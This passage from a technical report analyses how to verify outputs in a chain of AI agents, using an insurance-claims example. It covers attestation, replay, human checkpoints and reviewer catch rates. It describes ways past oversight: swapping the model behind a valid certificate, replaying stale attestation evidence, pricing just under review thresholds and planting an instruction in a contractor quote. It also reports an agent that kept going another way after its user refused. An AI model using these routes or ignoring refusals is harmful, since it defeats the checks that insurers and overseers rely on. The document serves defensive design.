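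They apply this to each gap in the evidence separately, so success at the overall task does not show that any particular gap has been closed. For v2's estimate, the insurer might require current local prices and a repair list that matches the damage. If the prices pass, the repair list still has to be checked. Their prototype let through no hazardous change in 29 test cases, but these cases tested whether it followed its own specification, so the result does not show how often it would fail in real use.

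In *From Trajectories to Evidence*, Zhuang, Lao and colleagues (2026) put a similar gate after each important step of a research agent. One checker compares the output with the available evidence. Another, before seeing the output, lists what the next step needs, so omissions in the output cannot influence the list. Neither sees the producer's private reasoning. The producer gets a limited number of attempts to fix any problems. If problems remain, the system stops that branch, returns to an earlier validated state or asks for help. Of 15 outputs at one hand-off, 11 passed on the first attempt.

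This is a good design for finding omissions, but it would not by itself repair a break. The producer and both checkers all run GLM-5.2 on the same company's infrastructure. Separate contexts keep one from copying another's reasoning, but anyone who replaced the model would control all three. Zhuang and colleagues also treat a pass only as permission to run the next step, and judge whether the idea worked from the experiment that follows.

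Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, let a verifier decide whether to accept work that it can read but not change. The verifier refuses the work if the evidence is weak, a check was skipped or the context is outdated. Restricting it to reading is sensible because a checker that rewrites the work becomes its author, and someone else then has to check the new version. Their log shows success in 1,791 of 1,800 verification events, but it classifies only 17 events as production use. These figures show that the gate operated, but not how often it admitted bad work.

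### Why attesting v3 repairs nothing at v2

The insurer controls v3 but not v2, and it cannot establish the boundary just by moving v3 onto trusted hardware. If v3 goes on applying the policy terms as before, the attestation shows that M₃ turned $8,200 into $7,700, which a rerun of v3 had already established, and v2 remains unverified. Having an employee confirm that $8,200 minus the $500 deductible is $7,700 would also leave v2 unverified.

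Now suppose the insurer adds a program at v3 that tests the estimate before applying the policy terms. The program could take either of two forms:

- It reruns M₂ on x and compares the result with e. This is recomputation, and it supplies the missing fact if M₂ is reproducible enough.
- It prices the damage from the insurer's own table and rejects any estimate more than 20% away. This is endorsement, and it is only as good as the table and the 20% margin.

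In both cases, the attestation establishes that the test ran on these inputs and that v3 did not skip it. The test restores verifiability, but outsiders who can't rerun it need the hardware to rely on its result. A verifier that can rerun the test may not need the hardware.

The arrangement can still fail if the program accepts v1's description without v1's signature, because an attacker at v2 could then replace it with one that suits the false estimate. It can also fail if the verifier does not confirm that the attested code is the approved test. Zhou similarly points out that hardware can show that some model ran correctly, but the agent's certificate has to establish that it was the authorised one.

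### What to arrange before the step runs

Some repairs are impossible unless the insurer prepares for them. The table follows from what each check needs as evidence.

| Check | Needed before v2 runs | When it can take place |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of v2 | Trusted hardware at the host, and an approved version of the code | Evidence must come from the run itself |
| Proof of v2's computation | A commitment to the model, and a host able to produce proofs | During or after the run, if the host keeps the necessary data |
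| Second run in parallel | A second host and a rule for comparing outputs | Before v3 starts |
| Replay | A signed record of the input, seed and settings | Afterwards, while the same model version is available |
| Human checkpoint, or a direct check of the estimate | A way to keep the description and the estimate | Any time after v2 has answered |

If the insurer begins to doubt v2 in June, after paying hundreds of claims since March, it can no longer obtain attestations for the runs behind those claims. It can replay those runs only if the host still offers the same model and the ledger holds the settings. An adjuster can review the old estimates if somebody kept them. A check made after payment can find a loss but can't prevent it. To prevent losses, the insurer has to withhold v4's payment credential until the check finishes, even if the check itself needs no preparation.

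The verdict determines how much of the chain has to run again. If the check accepts e unchanged, v3 and v4 can keep their outputs, and the auditor only has to confirm their runs. If the adjuster lowers the estimate to $4,000, v3 has to run again and approves $3,500, and v4 needs a new order for that amount. v1's work stands because it never depended on e. In branching chains, Wang and colleagues likewise follow the recorded dependencies and re-evaluate only what the change affects. The records must be complete, because a missing dependency leaves a stale result in use.

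### Payments and memories that outlast the check

Rerunning v4 after it has paid a claim can increase the overpayment. Suppose v4 has already transferred $7,700 when the adjuster lowers the estimate. If the insurer rewinds v4 to the point before the payment and runs it on the new approval, v4 sends another $3,500. The claimant now has $11,200, when the insurer should have recovered $4,200 of the first payment.

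Zheng and colleagues found that an agent restored to an earlier state can repeat a payment. Payment services recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but a restored agent tends to generate a new number, so the bank treats the request as a separate payment. In a test with a simulated bank, restoring an agent after a transfer produced a duplicate in all 10 trials, compared with none in 10 trials without a restore. The researchers also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call takes effect exactly once.

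Their proposed remedy logs every irreversible call outside the agent. If, after a restore, the agent repeats a call with the same amount and payee, the system returns the old response without paying again. If the amount or payee differs, the system blocks the call until someone explicitly opens a new branch. A second language model decides whether two calls match, which introduces its own errors. The researchers have not yet built the system.

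A system can restore its own state but cannot take back a message it has sent, which distributed systems engineers call the output commit problem. A boundary is therefore safest before the first irreversible action. In the claims chain, it can go anywhere between v2's answer and v4's transfer.

*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for deciding whether rewinding is safe when it is unavoidable. In the paper's example, an agent buying one laptop for a school saves its state, obtains approval and authorises payment to one supplier, then returns to the saved state to compare another. The restored workspace contains no trace of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or pay the second supplier too. The method instead works from a record the agent cannot alter, and either finds every safe way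 to continue or proves that none exists. The researchers checked its core in the proof assistant Lean.

Two of their results apply to repairs. A verdict holds only for the record the checker examined, so any later call requires a new check. The record must also show which calls refer to the same action, because a list of calls and authorisations is not enough. To rewind v4 safely, an insurer would have to record that the orders for $7,700 and $3,500 concern the same claim. The guarantee holds only if every tool call passes through the trusted software. It covers compliance with the purchasing policy, so a wrong estimate could still pass.

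Stored memory is harder to trace than a payment. Suppose v3 saves a note that storm damage to kitchens in this town costs about $8,200, and uses it to judge later claims. If the adjuster rejects the estimate, the insurer has to find the note, any summary that includes it and any decision that relied on it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, calls rollback the rarest capability. After such an agent deletes a record, its content can remain in material derived from it. Nguyen and Tran rightly require recovered work to pass their gate again, but their data contain no real rollback, so the rule remains untested. Until better tools exist, it is simpler to stop v3 from writing to lasting memory while the mark is in place.

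### Moving the unverifiable model to the end

Zhou also suggests avoiding the break by putting highly reproducible models inside the chain and the others at its ends, where no later agent uses their output. To rank models by reproducibility, Zhou ran nine of them repeatedly on the same prompts, with random sampling turned off, and measured the share of character positions at which two outputs agreed.

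| Model | Mean agreement between repeated runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

Outputs from different models matched at 11.4% of positions on average. A second run of Kimi K2.5 matches the first at only slightly more positions than another model's output would, so a rerun provides little evidence of which model answered. The ranking will soon be out of date because providers change their models and the servers that run them.

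Moving a model to the end of the chain works only if no other step needs its output. The insurer cannot put v2 last, because v3 needs the estimate. It could put an unreproducible model last to write the letter explaining the decision to the claimant. The letter would still be unverified, but no other result would depend on it.

Zhou's rule doesn't depend on what the last agent can do, so it would allow an unreproducible model at v4, which transfers the money. A safer version would allow such a model at the end only if it cannot take an irreversible action without a further check. The insurer could also keep the order of the chain and give v2 a more reproducible model. That would make reruns informative, but Zhou's figures measure only consistency, so the insurer would have to test separately whether the new model estimates repair costs as well as the old one.

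## Human checkpoints

If v2 has to stay in the middle of the chain, the insurer can ask a loss adjuster to review each estimate before v3 uses it. This is a human checkpoint, a boundary at which a named person examines a step's output and accepts or rejects it. It needs no special hardware and no help from v2's host, and many companies already work this way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which rely primarily on human evaluation. But the checkpoint works only if the adjuster notices a bad estimate, and in recent experiments people missed many of the errors researchers showed them.

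### From held estimate to signed decision

The procedure below takes the five conditions for a boundary and applies them to a human reviewer. It is an inference from those conditions, and existing studies test only parts of it.

1. Ordinary code holds the estimate back from v3 until a decision arrives.
2. The adjuster sees the claims officer's file with its photographs, v1's description and the estimate. The code fetches each from the insurer's own records and checks it against the hashes in the ledger. It leaves out any summary or justification that v2 wrote.
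3. The adjuster accepts, rejects or corrects the estimate and records a reason.
4. The adjuster signs the decision together with the hashes of the description and the approved estimate, the claim number and a random value chosen for this run.
5. The code checks the signature, hashes the estimate again and releases it to v3 only if the hashes match.

Leaving out v2's justification matters because whoever controls v2 also writes the justification. Anthropic made the same choice for a model that approves or blocks the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's prose, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. Adding the prose and the tool results made the model worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. A summary may also have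 dropped the warning that nobody has verified the estimate.

The last two steps prevent someone from getting approval for one action and then executing another. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing the reviewer the exact tool, file and recipient recorded by a trusted monitor, and checking again if any of these changes after the review.

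A rejection has to hold as firmly as an approval. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, then watched the agent continue another way and was unsure whether it still respected the refusal. If v2 can send a new estimate after every rejection, and the adjuster independently catches each bad one with 70% probability, the chance that at least one of three bad estimates gets through is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. It is safer for the adjuster to price the damage from scratch after the first rejection.

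### Signed approvals in a hash-linked log

*Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for recording such decisions and applies it to FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services. Five agents gather and package the evidence, and people sign off at six points. An official first defines which systems are in scope. Later approvals cover the inventory of those systems, the risks that remain after a security scan, the security plan, an independent assessor's report and the final authorisation.

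Three consecutive events show how an approval fits between two agents:

- E2, inventory collected: a pointer to the previous event, the time, a hash of the inventory, and the collecting agent's signature.
- E2a, inventory approved: a pointer to E2, the time, and the compliance officer's signature.
- E3, scan results: a pointer to E2a, the time, a hash of the scan report, and the scanning agent's signature.

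The approval points to E2, which contains a hash of the inventory, instead of including the hash itself. A running hash of the whole log would expose any later replacement of E2.

To check an approval, an auditor looks up the officer's public key in an identity registry and verifies the signature. The auditor then asks a separate proof server for evidence that the event is in the log, and verifies the server's signature on that evidence. The auditor repeats these checks while following the pointers backwards to the official who started the process.

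| Part of the record | Adjuster's approval in the claims chain | Approval in Malkapuram and colleagues' workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the approval | Hash of the estimate | Pointer to the event that holds the hash |
| Input to the step | Hash of v1's description | No separate field |
| Decision | Accept, reject or correct | Implied by the event's name |
| Reason | A sentence or two | No field |
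| Link to this run | Claim number and random value | Timestamp and place in the log |
| Reviewer | Signature | Signature |

The design leaves a gap that matters for a repair, because E3 holds a hash of the scan report but not of the inventory that the scanner read. The log therefore shows that an officer approved an inventory before the scan, but not that the agent scanned that inventory. In the claims chain, the code that releases the estimate closes this gap, and v3's input record lets an auditor confirm it. Malkapuram and colleagues describe how to record an approval, but they report no experiments and so offer no evidence on how carefully people approve.

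### What the insurer has to trust

Zhou assumes that the attacker cannot reach people, and this applies to the adjuster as well as the claims officer. Zhou's certificate rules add protection by allowing an agent to issue certificates only to other agents. No agent in the chain can therefore appoint its own human reviewer, so the adjuster's authority has to come from the insurer.

An honest adjuster with a secure key can still approve a bad estimate. The adjuster also has to know what kitchens cost, pay attention to this one, and be free to refuse. Someone who must clear 200 estimates a day, or whose manager reverses every rejection, is not really free to refuse. The insurer also has to trust the software on the adjuster's screen. An attacker who controls it can display $4,000 while the adjuster signs the hash of an estimate for $8,200.

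By signing, the adjuster endorses the figure, but the signature does not show what ran at v2. If the adjuster has accepted a hundred of v2's estimates, the insurer has some evidence that v2 is accurate, but the host could switch models tomorrow, so the next estimate still needs its own approval.

### The duty of human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will legally require some of these qualities in systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on its output, override a result and stop the system. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that companies using these systems also have duties that include providing competent human oversight.

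As of December 2026, the duty does not yet apply. The amending regulation that postponed it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new dates cover the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 14 is in the second. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems has appeared. It concerns quality management, so providers still have no finished standard for human oversight.

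The claims chain probably falls outside Article 14. Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but does not mention claims for damaged property. Article 14 also does not require a signature tied to exact bytes, so an insurer could comply with it and still be unable to prove that v3 used the estimate the adjuster approved.

### How many bad estimates get through

Let b be the share of v2's estimates that are bad, and d the share of those that the adjuster catches. The share of all estimates that are bad and still reach v3 is

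b(1 − d)

With b = 1% and d = 70%, this gives 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003, so 3 bad estimates per 1,000 get through, compared with 10 without any review. Both inputs are assumptions. The insurer can estimate b from past claims, but d is harder to know and cannot be inferred from approval rates. An adjuster who catches 70% of the bad estimates and never rejects a good one approves 99.3% of all estimates, while a perfect adjuster approves 99%.

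For this reason, the approval rates developers publish are suggestive at best. Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are presumably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do object to larger decisions, though plans may also give them more to disagree with.

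In an Anthropic experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these requests. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. A model acting as approver blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

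Anthropic published these results to justify replacing permission requests with that model, and the testers had none of their own files at risk, so the figure for people at work may be higher than 13.6%. The decline over a session is more worrying for an insurer. Some of it may be due to the kind of tester who gets through 50 requests, but one would also expect fatigue to cause a decline.

Reports from real use also point to fatigue and habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of users wrote rules in advance, including rules that made the agent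 ask first. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

People can miss an agent's errors even when they have time and can examine the work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent and a series of small Python tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not expose. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an insurer gains little by asking its adjusters how sure they are.

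Domain experts also miss errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted.

Hossain and colleagues tested a task closer to reviewing a chain. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from raw invoice rows, then asks to send it. The file name and recipient look fine, so only someone who knows the original instruction and where the file came from can see the problem. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when shown a short description of the action, 32.5% when shown the original instruction and a full log of events, and 24.2% when shown the same facts linked into one statement of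 the consequence.

The last column below applies each catch rate to a queue in which 1% of outputs are bad.

| Reviewers | What they had to catch | Share caught | Bad outputs passing per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers (Anthropic) | A dangerous command among routine requests | 13.6% | 8.6 |
| Physicians (Biro and colleagues) | Planted errors in messages to patients | About 25–33% | About 7 |
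| Programmers (Dissanayake and colleagues) | A defect that automatic checks missed | 39.4% | 6.1 |
| Volunteers with a short description (Hossain and colleagues) | An action that broke the user's instruction | 45.0% | 5.5 |
| Volunteers with linked evidence (Hossain and colleagues) | The same | 75.8% | 2.4 |

Only the volunteers with linked evidence exceeded the 70% in the example. None of these groups reviewed repair estimates, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that experiments on oversight mostly use artificial tasks. A loss adjuster who prices kitchens every week may do much better. But an attacker will choose figures that look plausible, and an estimate that is 15% too high is harder to spot than one of $40,000 for a small kitchen. A catch rate measured on honest mistakes therefore probably overstates protection against fraud.

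### What helps reviewers

Most of the improvement in Hossain and colleagues' study came from giving people the original instruction and the history of events. Linking the facts may have helped further, but the adjusted difference was a 7.9-point reduction, with an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Linking did not help with violations that depended on several earlier steps, since both groups approved 7 of 30. The extra evidence also slowed decisions, from a median of 16.3 seconds with the short description to 38.6 with the full log and 33.2 with the linked version.

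Better information also made people slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. The volunteers with linked evidence rejected 14.2% of them. At that rate, a queue of 1,000 estimates with 10 bad ones would produce about 140 wrongful rejections while stopping seven or eight bad payments. There would probably be fewer wrongful rejections in practice, since people who know that trouble is rare tend to be less suspicious, but they would also catch fewer bad estimates.

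Showing reviewers an AI's verdict can make them less accurate than showing them the evidence alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Search results and quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict removed the benefit, because people followed the verdict when it was wrong.

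The adjuster has to see v2's estimate to review it, but the insurer can show it last. The adjuster first looks at the photographs and the policy file and writes down a rough figure, then sees v2's $8,200. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide before they saw the AI's advice reduced over-reliance. The evidence must also come from the insurer's records rather than v2's selection, since *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, warns that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive.

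These aids may stop working over time. When Jain and colleagues retested the same pool of raters after more practice, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were alone.

Skill and feedback also seem to matter. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners resolved 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The share of defects resolved rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions performed. The study had no comparison group without this feedback, so practice may explain part of the rise.

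Seeing a mistake also seems to make people more attentive, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small. The tasks also differed in difficulty, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

An insurer could use this by regularly planting false estimates in the queue and telling adjusters afterwards which ones they missed. The code would remove the planted estimates before v3 could act on them. This would also measure d on the insurer's own work. If adjusters caught 35 of 50 planted estimates, d would be around 70%, with a plausible range of roughly 56% to 81%.

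Adding a second adjuster helps less than multiplying their miss rates suggests, because some errors are hard for everyone. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the share of participants who resolved the defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Suppose half of the bad estimates are as hard as the first task and the other half are as easy as the second. One adjuster would miss 58.5% of them, and two would both miss about 45%, compared with 34% if their misses were independent. A second opinion is still worth having on a large claim. In a follow-up by Jain and colleagues, individual raters with access to evidence were right 75.1% of the time, while the majority verdict on each sentence was right 84.5% of the time.

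### When a checkpoint is enough

A human checkpoint is enough when the outputs are few, each one matters, and a competent person can judge the result from the evidence. A kitchen estimate meets the last requirement because an adjuster can count the damaged cabinets and look up their price without knowing anything about v2's model.

Even at a constant catch rate, more errors get through as the number of outputs grows. An insurer that reviews 200 large claims a year, with b = 1% and d = 70%, should expect to miss 0.6 bad estimates. One that reviews 10,000 should expect to miss 30. At the policy limit of $10,000 per claim, these could cost the larger insurer up to $300,000 a year. It would probably miss more than 30, because reviewers would tire with so many claims and d would fall.

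Reviewing only some of the estimates can improve accuracy, but it leaves the rest unverified. Jain and colleagues sent people only the sentences on which the AI fact-checker was unsure, about 15% of the total. With evidence and majority votes, this raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The selection must not depend on the confidence v2 reports, since an attacker can report any confidence it likes. A fixed threshold has a similar weakness. If adjusters see only estimates above $5,000, an attacker will submit estimates just below that amount.

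The amount of review needed can also be hard to predict. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work, and the other needed review of 29.6%.

A program can do some of the reviewing. Hossain and colleagues' monitor tracks where each file came from and blocks actions that break the user's instructions. In tests with two small models, it cut runs with an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, out of 120 runs each. They suggest letting the program decide the clear cases and sending people the ones it cannot decide, with a list of the missing evidence. The insurer would then rely on the program for every estimate that an adjuster does not see, and would have to confirm that the program ran. Anthropic,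 whose approving model did much better than the testers, still advises careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

A checkpoint is a poor choice when the reviewer can't judge the output by looking at it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and calls for supervision while the agent works. The insurer can't supervise v2 while it works, because v2 runs on somebody else's server. If v2 produced a flood-risk model with a million data points instead of a repair estimate, an adjuster's signature would be very weak evidence that the output was correct. Human review also can't help if a contract or a regulator permits only one model, because the insurer then needs evidence of which model ran.

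## Attestation by trusted hardware

When the insurer has to know which model produced an estimate, it needs evidence that does not depend on the host's word. Remote attestation is signed evidence from a trusted execution environment (TEE) about which code is running in it. The processor signs with a key that its maker has certified and that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The insurer therefore relies on the chip maker rather than the host for this evidence.

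### The roles in RFC 9334

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gives the common vocabulary for this process. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, released it as an informational document, RFC 9334.

The server that runs v2 is the *attester*, because it produces evidence about its own state. A *verifier* appraises the evidence (judges it against a policy) and issues a result. The *relying party* acts on that result. In the claims chain, the verifier could be a program the insurer runs, and the relying party is the code that holds v2's estimate back from v3.

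The evidence consists mainly of *measurements*, which are hashes of code or data. A program altered by an attacker could report the original's hash, so no program should measure itself. In Birkholz and colleagues' example, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. The kernel could then measure an application. An altered kernel can report a false hash for the application, but it cannot change its own hash, which the bootloader has already recorded.

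The verifier also sends a *nonce*, a random value chosen for one request, and the attester must include it in the evidence it signs. Without a nonce, the host could record good evidence on Monday and present it on Friday. The RFC also allows synchronised clocks or shared epoch numbers to show that evidence is recent, but a nonce is simpler here because the insurer already sends v2 a message for every claim.

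The chip maker, as *endorser*, confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. A *reference value provider* publishes the measurements that approved software should produce. The verifier then checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with the published values.

After a successful appraisal, the insurer still has to decide what to do. Birkholz and colleagues treat trust as a choice that the relying party makes under its own policy. The insurer might accept software that is one version out of date for a small claim but refuse it for a large one.

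### One attested run across processor and GPU

A program on an ordinary processor controls v2, but the model runs on a graphics processor (GPU), so the evidence has to cover both. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that does this with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The steps below adapt Omega's protocol to v2 and add the claim number and the comparison with the ledger.

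1. The host starts a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host's own software cannot read or alter it. The processor measures the first program in the machine, and further measurements cover each program that loads after it.
2. Software inside the machine obtains signed evidence from the GPU about its identity, its firmware version and its confidential mode. It then opens an encrypted channel to the GPU.
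3. The insurer sends a nonce. The processor signs a report that contains its measurement, the nonce, the hash of the GPU's report and the hash of a public key created inside the machine.
4. The insurer's verifier checks the signatures on both reports, the measurements and the nonce.
5. The insurer sends v1's description, with the claim number and a second nonce.
6. Software inside the machine measures the model and v2's code, unless it has already done so, and runs the model on the description.
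7. The software hashes the description and the estimate, and returns the estimate with a second report that covers both hashes, the earlier measurements and the second nonce.
8. The insurer's code compares the hashes with those in the ledger and releases the estimate to v3.

If the processor's report includes the hash of the GPU's report, the host cannot later substitute a different GPU's report. An outside auditor would also need the second report to be signed with a key that the first report covers. A secret shared by the insurer and v2 would be enough for the insurer, but an auditor could not tell from it which of them wrote the report.

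By step 4, the insurer knows only what the machine has loaded. To link the evidence to the estimate, the second report has to contain a value such as

d = H(n ‖ H(x) ‖ H(e))

where H is the hash function, ‖ joins two strings, n is the second nonce, x is the description and e is the estimate. Trusted hardware can confirm which software supplied d, but it does not follow the calculation and would accept any d from that software. To conclude that e = M₂(x), the insurer needs three facts:

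- The signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
- The measurement matches the approved software.
- The approved software produces d only after running M₂ on x and obtaining e.

Someone has to establish the third fact by reading the source code of each new version. If another function changed the estimate after the code hashed it, the evidence would still be valid but would cover the wrong number.

In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) tested the link between output and evidence. Sokolov started from an *action evidence package*, a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what resulted. Sokolov then put the hash of the result and a nonce into a quote, a signed statement from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is a security chip that stores measurements of what a machine has loaded.

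The checker accepted a fresh quote from a machine in the expected state. It flagged a quote in which the model's measurement had changed and an old quote presented under a new nonce, and it rejected a forged result attached to a genuine quote. The test used a software TPM emulator and a stand-in for the model's measurement, so it supports the protocol's logic but provides no evidence about real hardware.

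Sokolov's design also gives separate verdicts on whether an action was authorised and on the state of the machine. The verdicts are most revealing when the log shows that the action was authorised but the machine fails appraisal. Zhou's attack, which uses a valid certificate and a substituted model, would produce this combination if the evidence included a measurement of the model.

Attestation links a result to the machine that produced it, even when the model's outputs vary from run to run. A third party still cannot regenerate the same estimate but no longer needs to, so attestation can repair a step like v2, whose model has no reproducibility commitment.

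### Recorded evidence that passed as new

A verifier that sends a nonce must also check that the same nonce comes back inside the signed evidence. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) reports that part of Veraison, a widely used open-source verifier, omitted this check. Veraison handles each type of evidence with a separate module, called a scheme, and Sokolov audited five of them.

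| Scheme | Type of evidence | Compares the nonce? |
|---|---|---|
| psa-iot | Arm's platform for connected devices | Yes |
| arm-cca | Arm's confidential virtual machines | Yes |
| sevsnp | AMD's confidential virtual machines | Yes |
| tpm-enacttrust | TPM | No |
| parsec-tpm | TPM | No |

The fault was hard to notice because Veraison issued a new nonce for each session and repeated it in the final result, which made the result look fresh. The two TPM schemes checked only the signature and the measurements, not whether the quote contained that nonce. Someone who had captured one good quote could submit it again after changing the software on the machine, and Veraison would still approve it. Sokolov confirmed this by running tpm-enacttrust and reading parsec-tpm's source code. The runs used an emulated TPM, but a physical chip would not prevent the replay because the missing check is in the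 verifier.

To fix the fault, the scheme has to pass the nonce from the quote to Veraison's policy engine, and a policy has to compare it with the nonce for the current session. With both in place, the same quote passed in its own session and failed in a later one. Sokolov reported the fault on 28 June 2026. On 10 July, a contributor proposed a code change that passes the nonce to the policy engine, and a maintainer approved it. The change does not include the comparison rule, so anyone who relies on these schemes needs to check that their own policy does. An insurer can test any verifier for this fault by resubmitting evidence from an earlier session under a new nonce.

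A fresh nonce does not guarantee that the attested software is using current data. In their survey of trusted hardware for agents, *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out that an operator can return a TEE to an older snapshot. If v2 keeps a table of local prices and updates it every month, the host could restore January's table in June without changing the measurement of v2's code. Bodea and colleagues give each record in Omega's storage a counter that can only increase, so that the software can detect when old data returns. The insurer could also require v2's report to include the hash of the price table.

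### Questions that valid evidence leaves open

A measurement identifies a file of model weights, but someone must also have approved that file. The insurer therefore needs a signed list of permitted hashes, for example in v2's certificate. It must also confirm that the evidence covers the weights, because not every deployment measures its model, as Sokolov notes. If the provider keeps the weights secret, the insurer can compare the hash only with one the provider published. A match then shows that the weights have not changed since publication. If someone corrupted the model during training, as Forough and colleagues warn, the corrupted version will pass every later check.

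Tools raise a similar problem. Suppose v2 looks up the price of kitchen cabinets through another company's service. The evidence can cover the service's name and v2's permission to use it, but the service's code runs on a different machine. The company can change that code without affecting any hash at v2.

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes AttestMCP, an extension that adds some protection to MCP, the protocol that agents use to reach tools. Each tool server presents a certificate listing what the server may do, and each message carries an authentication code and a nonce. In the researchers' tests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 52.8% to 12.4%, and AttestMCP added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message.

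AttestMCP does not show what code a tool runs, because its certificate contains the server's name, permitted functions, issuer and validity dates, but no hash of the software. Before issuing the certificate, the authority checks who controls a web domain or a software registry account. Forough and colleagues list AttestMCP as backed by TEEs, but they describe attesting tool servers as a design problem with no standard solution. Until someone solves it, the insurer should treat an outside price service as another unverified step.

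The input can be wrong even if v2 runs perfectly. A contractor's quotation in the claims file might contain a hidden instruction to price every cabinet as solid oak. If v1 copies the instruction into its description, v2's model may follow it, and the evidence will correctly show that the approved model ran on that description. Omega limits what a misled agent can do by checking each tool call outside the agent. Its rules can require the user's permission for a transfer or allow a purchase only once, but such rules would not correct an inflated estimate.

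Attestation also does not show that the estimate is right, so an insurer that doubts v2's accuracy still needs an adjuster or a direct check of the figure.

### Attested agents do not add up to an attested chain

Suppose the insurer and v2's host run all four agents in TEEs. The insurer then receives four valid reports, where xᵢ is the input to agent vᵢ and yᵢ is its output:

y₁ = M₁(x₁), y₂ = M₂(x₂), y₃ = M₃(x₃), y₄ = M₄(x₄)

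The insurer wants to conclude that the payment y₄ follows from the claims officer's file. This requires that x₁ is the file and that x₂ = y₁, x₃ = y₂ and x₄ = y₃. No single report establishes these equalities, because each TEE handles only its own input and output. If the reports omit the hashes of inputs and outputs, all four can be valid even if they come from four different claims. The insurer can check the equalities using the ledger, because each hand-off record contains a hash that can be matched with the reports on either side.

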